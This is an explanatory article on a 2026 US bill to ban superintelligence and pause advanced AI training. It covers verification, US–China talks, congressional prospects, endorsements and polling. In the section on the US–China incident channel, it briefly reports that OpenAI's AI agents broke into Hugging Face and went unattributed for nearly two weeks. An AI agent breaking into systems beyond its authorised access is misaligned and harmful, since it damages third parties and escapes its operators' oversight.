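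The plan also does not destroy the chips, so a country could leave the agreement and begin training almost immediately. With 100,000 H100s, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. By comparison, North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and did not test a bomb until October 2006. Other countries would have much less time to respond to a country that resumed AI training, unless the agreement made it slow to switch the chips back to training.

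Delay could also make an agreement harder to enforce. In 2025 the institute believed its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that controlling training would not be enough once someone had built a model that could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research. Governments would then have to control how people used existing models, which would need far more intrusive inspections. No model is known to be capable of destroying humanity, but METR's finding that AI has helped to double the pace of Anthropic's progress suggests that automation of research is well under way. An agreement reached in 2027 might therefore need these stricter controls, which the 2025 draft was meant to make unnecessary.

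Verification could still detect large projects. Building a superintelligence with current methods would probably take a very large number of chips, and a huge data center would be difficult to hide from satellites, utilities and its own employees. Inspections would be much less reliable against a small project using a much more efficient method. They could delay superintelligence, perhaps by many years, but they could not guarantee that nobody would ever build it.

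### What governments agreed to in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi's talks in Washington that September produced much less than Sanders wanted. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a brief report from China's state news agency, describes the same two agreements. Neither mentions a limit on what companies may build.

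The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the English report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence.

The incident channel could still be useful. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the attack for a government operation, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The channel also works only if somebody notices the problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so for most of that time the White House would have had nothing to tell Beijing.

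Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963. Later that year, the two governments agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect, because they could not agree on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles nine years after setting up the hotline. An AI channel might similarly lead to stricter agreements, and the MIRI plan would also begin with measures to build confidence. But AI is developing so quickly that a nine-year wait would be worrying.

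Trump showed little interest in going further. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of his next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said shortly beforehand that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control. Shared tests would help with any later agreement, since inspectors need to measure abilities in the same way, but the tests would not give either country the right to inspect the other's data centers.

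Others in Washington also wanted inspections, including some who do not support a permanent ban. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Steinhauser, who declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban, had asked earlier in the month for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

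During the week of the talks, technology chief executives also urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Companies have a reason to prefer international rules, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. But the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution, so the UN cannot impose a ban unless both governments allow it.

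Britain proposed a broader approach on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would agree that people must always remain in control of AI. The compact would also cover disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, a danger the Sanders–Casar bill also addresses.

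The compact has the advantage of bringing the United States and China into the same negotiation as most other large economies. But the G20's declarations are not binding, and three months earlier its members had endorsed the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating AI regulators. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law, the opposite order from Sanders and Casar. If every government did the same, no country would have tested binding rules at home before asking others to adopt them. The Sanders–Casar bill would at least give the United States experience inspecting American companies, which could help negotiators decide what to ask of China.

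## Who supports the bill, and can it pass?

The bill will almost certainly lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce it, but Trump, who opposes most limits on AI, can veto it until January 2029. Its public supporters are mostly progressives and people who work on AI. Many other politicians now call for strict AI rules, but few call for a permanent ban.

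### Where the bill stands

Sanders's version is S. 5493 and Casar's is H.R. 10538, according to *Congress*, a petition from the environmental group Food & Water Watch that asks lawmakers to sponsor the bill. Axios called Casar a cosponsor, but he leads a separate House version, since House members can sponsor bills only in their own chamber. Coverage through early December mentions no hearing, vote or Republican cosponsor for either version.

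Most bills die in committee because the chair never schedules a hearing. The House often divides a broad bill among several committees. This one would create a department, new crimes and a duty to negotiate abroad, so more than one chair could hold it up. If it got out of committee, the House could pass it by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can usually prevent a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. Both chambers would have to pass the same text before it went to the president. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber.

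House members can get around their leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. In November 2025, four Republicans and the Democrats used one to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. Casar could try this too, but it would not help the bill pass the Senate.

Even uncontroversial bills usually fail. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, fewer than 2% of bills became law in their own right. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it needs a new number, committee referral and list of cosponsors. Vermont re-elected Sanders in 2024, so he can reintroduce his version as soon as the new Congress meets.

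### What the midterms mean for reintroduction

The election of 3 November 2026, for the whole House and about a third of the Senate, could not realistically have produced a Senate able to override Trump's veto. Democrats and the independents who sit with them held 47 seats beforehand. To reach the 67 needed for an override, they would have had to win 20 of the 22 seats Republicans were defending and lose none of their own. Reaching the 60 needed to end a filibuster would have taken 13 of those seats. Nearly every Democrat would then have had to support the ban, and many have not.

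Party control of Congress has a smaller effect on the bill. The majority party in each chamber picks the committee chairs, and a sympathetic chair could hold a public hearing on a reintroduced bill and demand documents from AI companies. The bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could still veto it.

The campaign also gave the sponsors new potential supporters to approach. The Big Picture and Beeton (2026) wrote in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* that AI regulation and data centers mattered more in the midterms than most people had expected. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year halt to new data centers, and Amy Acton, the Democrat running for governor of Ohio, wanted a conditional one. But opposing data centers over noise and electricity bills does not commit a candidate to banning superintelligence.

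### Who has endorsed it

Cappelletti reports that some current AI company employees and outside experts signed on to the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind thinks the most likely outcome on the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These are informed opinions, but a few signatures do not show what most of their colleagues think. Neither company has endorsed the bill.

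Food & Water Watch also supports the bill. In its petition, the group claims that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%, an argument more typical of AI safety campaigners than of environmental groups. Sanders's campaign against data centers may have made this alliance easier.

The bill's support in Congress comes mostly from progressives. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that they considered the ban a top priority for Congress and for anyone seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. Sanders said that candidates "have got to start talking about it now".

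AI safety groups that share the sponsors' fears still have reasons to hesitate over the bill. Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse their ban. A group like this needs Republican votes for any bill it endorses.

### Democratic leaders and the 2028 candidates

Sanders had trouble winning over possible Democratic presidential candidates even before the bill. In August he asked AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and Axios asked nearly 20 of these candidates about the idea (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). None embraced it, and about half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the House version of Sanders's data center bill, but her chief of staff would not comment on halting the technology.

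Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, was the only one who answered directly. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, before turning to energy supplies. The bill that Sanders announced the following month addresses that question through the new Department.

On September 8, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Within about a day, at least 22 governors and members of Congress, all but three of them Democrats, responded with calls for AI legislation.

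Several of their proposals overlap with the bill, as the accounts collected by The Big Picture and Beeton show. Ro Khanna came closest, with a proposal for a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, and criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Buttigieg made the same comparisons and said that "of course" AI threatens humanity. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wanted a regulatory system that "allows the research to continue". Newsom signed two state AI safety bills and later that month ordered officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released his own plan the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill.

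These Democrats called for regulation even though a permanent ban had already been proposed. Khanna's proposed agency and penalties could fit into a compromise with Sanders, but Murphy's insistence on continued research would be hard to combine with a pause. Some Democrats are openly hostile to Sanders's approach. In March, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called the data center moratorium "idiocy" and said it would help China move faster.

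### Republicans, the White House and AI companies

Steve Bannon is the best-known conservative in this debate. He signed the 2025 statement and opposes data centers, but he has not endorsed the bill, which would commit the government to the kind of international agreement he distrusts.

Elected Republicans who worry about AI have mostly backed other measures, such as Josh Hawley's bills on federal testing and companies' liability. This shows that some Republicans would regulate AI, but it doesn't make them likely to vote for a ban.

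Trump's September attack on a "globalist scheme" concerned AI controls in general, and he has not publicly singled out this bill. Vice President JD Vance, another opponent, shares Sanders's concern about the concentration of power in large technology companies but thinks the government should stay out. When AI executives called for government oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Vance suspects that the biggest companies want rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and the bill's charters could have that effect.

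Cappelletti places Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among the AI industry leaders at odds with Trump because they want more oversight, but none of them is known to have endorsed the ban. They would lose far less under a common set of rules than under a law that stopped their companies' most valuable research and could send their engineers to prison.

### What the polls measure

Polls show that Americans are worried about the pace of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Labow (2026) published the results for AP-NORC in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a separate poll of voters, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How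 US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the poll closest to the bill's subject.

| Poll | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When to develop superintelligence | 64%: not until scientists agree it is safe and controllable |
| Reported by Gold, 16 September 2026 | Voters | Speed of AI | Half: too fast |
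| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Adults | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Reported by Mousicos, 30 October 2026 | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 3 November 2026 | Registered voters | Importance of limiting data center construction | 42%: very important or the most important issue |

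None of these questions measures support for the bill. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a voluntary slowdown, safety inspections, or better protection for jobs. People who oppose companies building superintelligence might not want to imprison anyone for it, and they might accept a government project or change their minds if scientists found a way to control superintelligence.

Americans also have conflicting priorities for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation, so at least three in ten must have said both. A pause would make these people choose between the two, and the poll does not show which they would choose.

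Support often falls when a general idea becomes a specific law. In 2016, national polls found that more than four in five Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. That November, Maine voted about 52% to 48% against a ballot measure that would have required checks for most private gun sales. Maine has many hunters and is not typical of the country, but opponents also had a written law whose details they could criticize.

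A better poll on the Sanders–Casar bill would describe the bill and its likely drawbacks. Pollsters could ask whether people favor a law that permanently bans AI better than humans at most mental work, stops companies from training larger models for several years, and allows prison terms of up to 20 years. For half the sample, they could add that China had not agreed to stop. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the argument about a race with China matters to voters.

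Existing polls show that politicians have room to act on AI. Ortutay and Linley Sanders report that two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A Democrat who wants to win people over could reasonably choose a more moderate plan than Bernie Sanders's, since the polls don't show that those adults would insist on a ban.

### Do narrower bills have a better chance?

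Narrower bills have better prospects, mainly because many of them have sponsors from both parties and would leave AI research legal. One example is the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center, into law, a much smaller change than creating a new department with power over every large training run.

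| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Republican and Democrat | Establish the federal testing center in law | Discussion draft |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Democrat and Republican | Produce voluntary guidelines | Introduced in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Democrat and Republican | Let an official order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down | Introduced in 2026 |
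| S. 2938 | Republican and Democrat | Require federal testing of the largest models | In committee, with sponsors seeking a vote |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Both parties | Control exports of advanced technology to high-risk buyers | Sent to the Senate Banking Committee in April 2026 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Both parties | Let victims of sexual deepfakes sue | Passed the Senate in January 2026 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Independent and Democrat | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI | Introduced in September 2026 |

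The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) is the source for the export bill's progress. The *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which the law firm Steptoe compiled in June, records the Senate's vote on deepfakes. It also shows that a narrow bill can easily stall too. A proposal to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates had not advanced past introduction, even though any member of Congress could be a victim of such material.

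Congress has acted most easily against familiar harms with identifiable victims. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. Legislators did not have to predict what future AI would do, and almost nobody wanted to defend the conduct the act punished.

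Broader AI bills run into a dispute over state law. Many Republicans want a single federal standard that overrides state rules, while most Democrats want to keep laws such as California's SB 53 unless Congress replaces them with something at least as strong. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a moratorium on state AI regulation. Any comprehensive federal law would have to settle this dispute, and even a bill with sponsors from both parties could fail over it.

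The bills most likely to pass would do the least about the dangers Sanders describes. Giving the testing center a permanent legal basis would not by itself let officials stop a training run, and companies could ignore voluntary guidelines. The shutdown bill and S. 2938 are a better compromise between political support and effectiveness, because they have sponsors in both parties and would impose binding duties on developers.

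Casar is also pursuing narrower measures. He told Semafor that Congress should restrict AI surveillance and stop the government from buying people's personal data from brokers. Progressives and hardline conservatives have worked together on surveillance before, so Congress may pass a privacy law long before one on superintelligence.

### Can a bill that will not pass still change policy?

Sanders's record on data centers is the best evidence that the bill can pass. Axios reports that in late 2025 he became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on them, and that most Democrats asked about the idea rejected it. By August 2026, candidates from both parties supported state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest sites, but his national bill had not advanced.

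It is hard to know how much of this Sanders caused. Voters turned sharply against data centers over the same period, and 70% opposed having one in their community, according to a Fox News poll that Axios cites. Politicians could have changed their positions because of angry residents and high electricity bills even if Sanders had said nothing. He probably helped by giving them a policy to adopt, but superintelligence does not face the same kind of local opposition.

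The September wave of Democratic AI plans is even weaker evidence. It came soon after Sanders and Casar announced the ban, but the Democrats behind the plans were responding directly to Coxon's resignation. OpenAI decided in August to pause some training after Sanders had asked for a pause, but the company attributed the decision to its own security failures.

Sanders has tried this approach for longer on health insurance. His 2013 bill for a single national insurance program had no Senate cosponsors. His 2017 version had 16, including Harris, Elizabeth Warren and Cory Booker, who all ran for president in 2020. Joe Biden opposed the idea, won the nomination and the presidency, and expanded subsidies for private insurance instead. Sanders changed what Democratic candidates debated, but his program did not become law. A similar outcome is plausible for superintelligence in 2028.

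A 2022 study gives little reason to expect the Sanders–Casar bill to help a more moderate one, although supporters of ambitious bills sometimes argue that an extreme proposal makes moderate ones look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about moderate and radical groups within the animal rights and climate movements. They became more supportive of the moderates when the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the radicals only had an extreme agenda. Sanders and Casar have a radical goal, but they are pursuing it through ordinary legislation.

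The bill could also make compromise harder. Opponents could describe any new testing rule as a first step toward banning AI, and a Republican who might have voted for inspections could fear appearing to side with Sanders. Supporters could also reject weaker bills. In 1974 two leading Democrats, Edward Kennedy and Wilbur Mills, offered a compromise on national health insurance that moved toward President Nixon's plan. Labor unions opposed it, partly because they expected a better deal from the Congress to be elected that November, and no national plan passed.

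So far, there is little sign of this happening with AI. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their voluntary guidelines on the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban, and Hawley and Blumenthal kept pressing for a vote on their testing bill. No lawmaker is known to have abandoned a narrower proposal because of the ban. The test will come if one of those proposals reaches the floor and needs progressive votes. Sanders and Casar could then vote for it and keep campaigning for a ban, or hold out for a stronger bill under a different president. Holding out would leave the companies without those rules until at least 2029.
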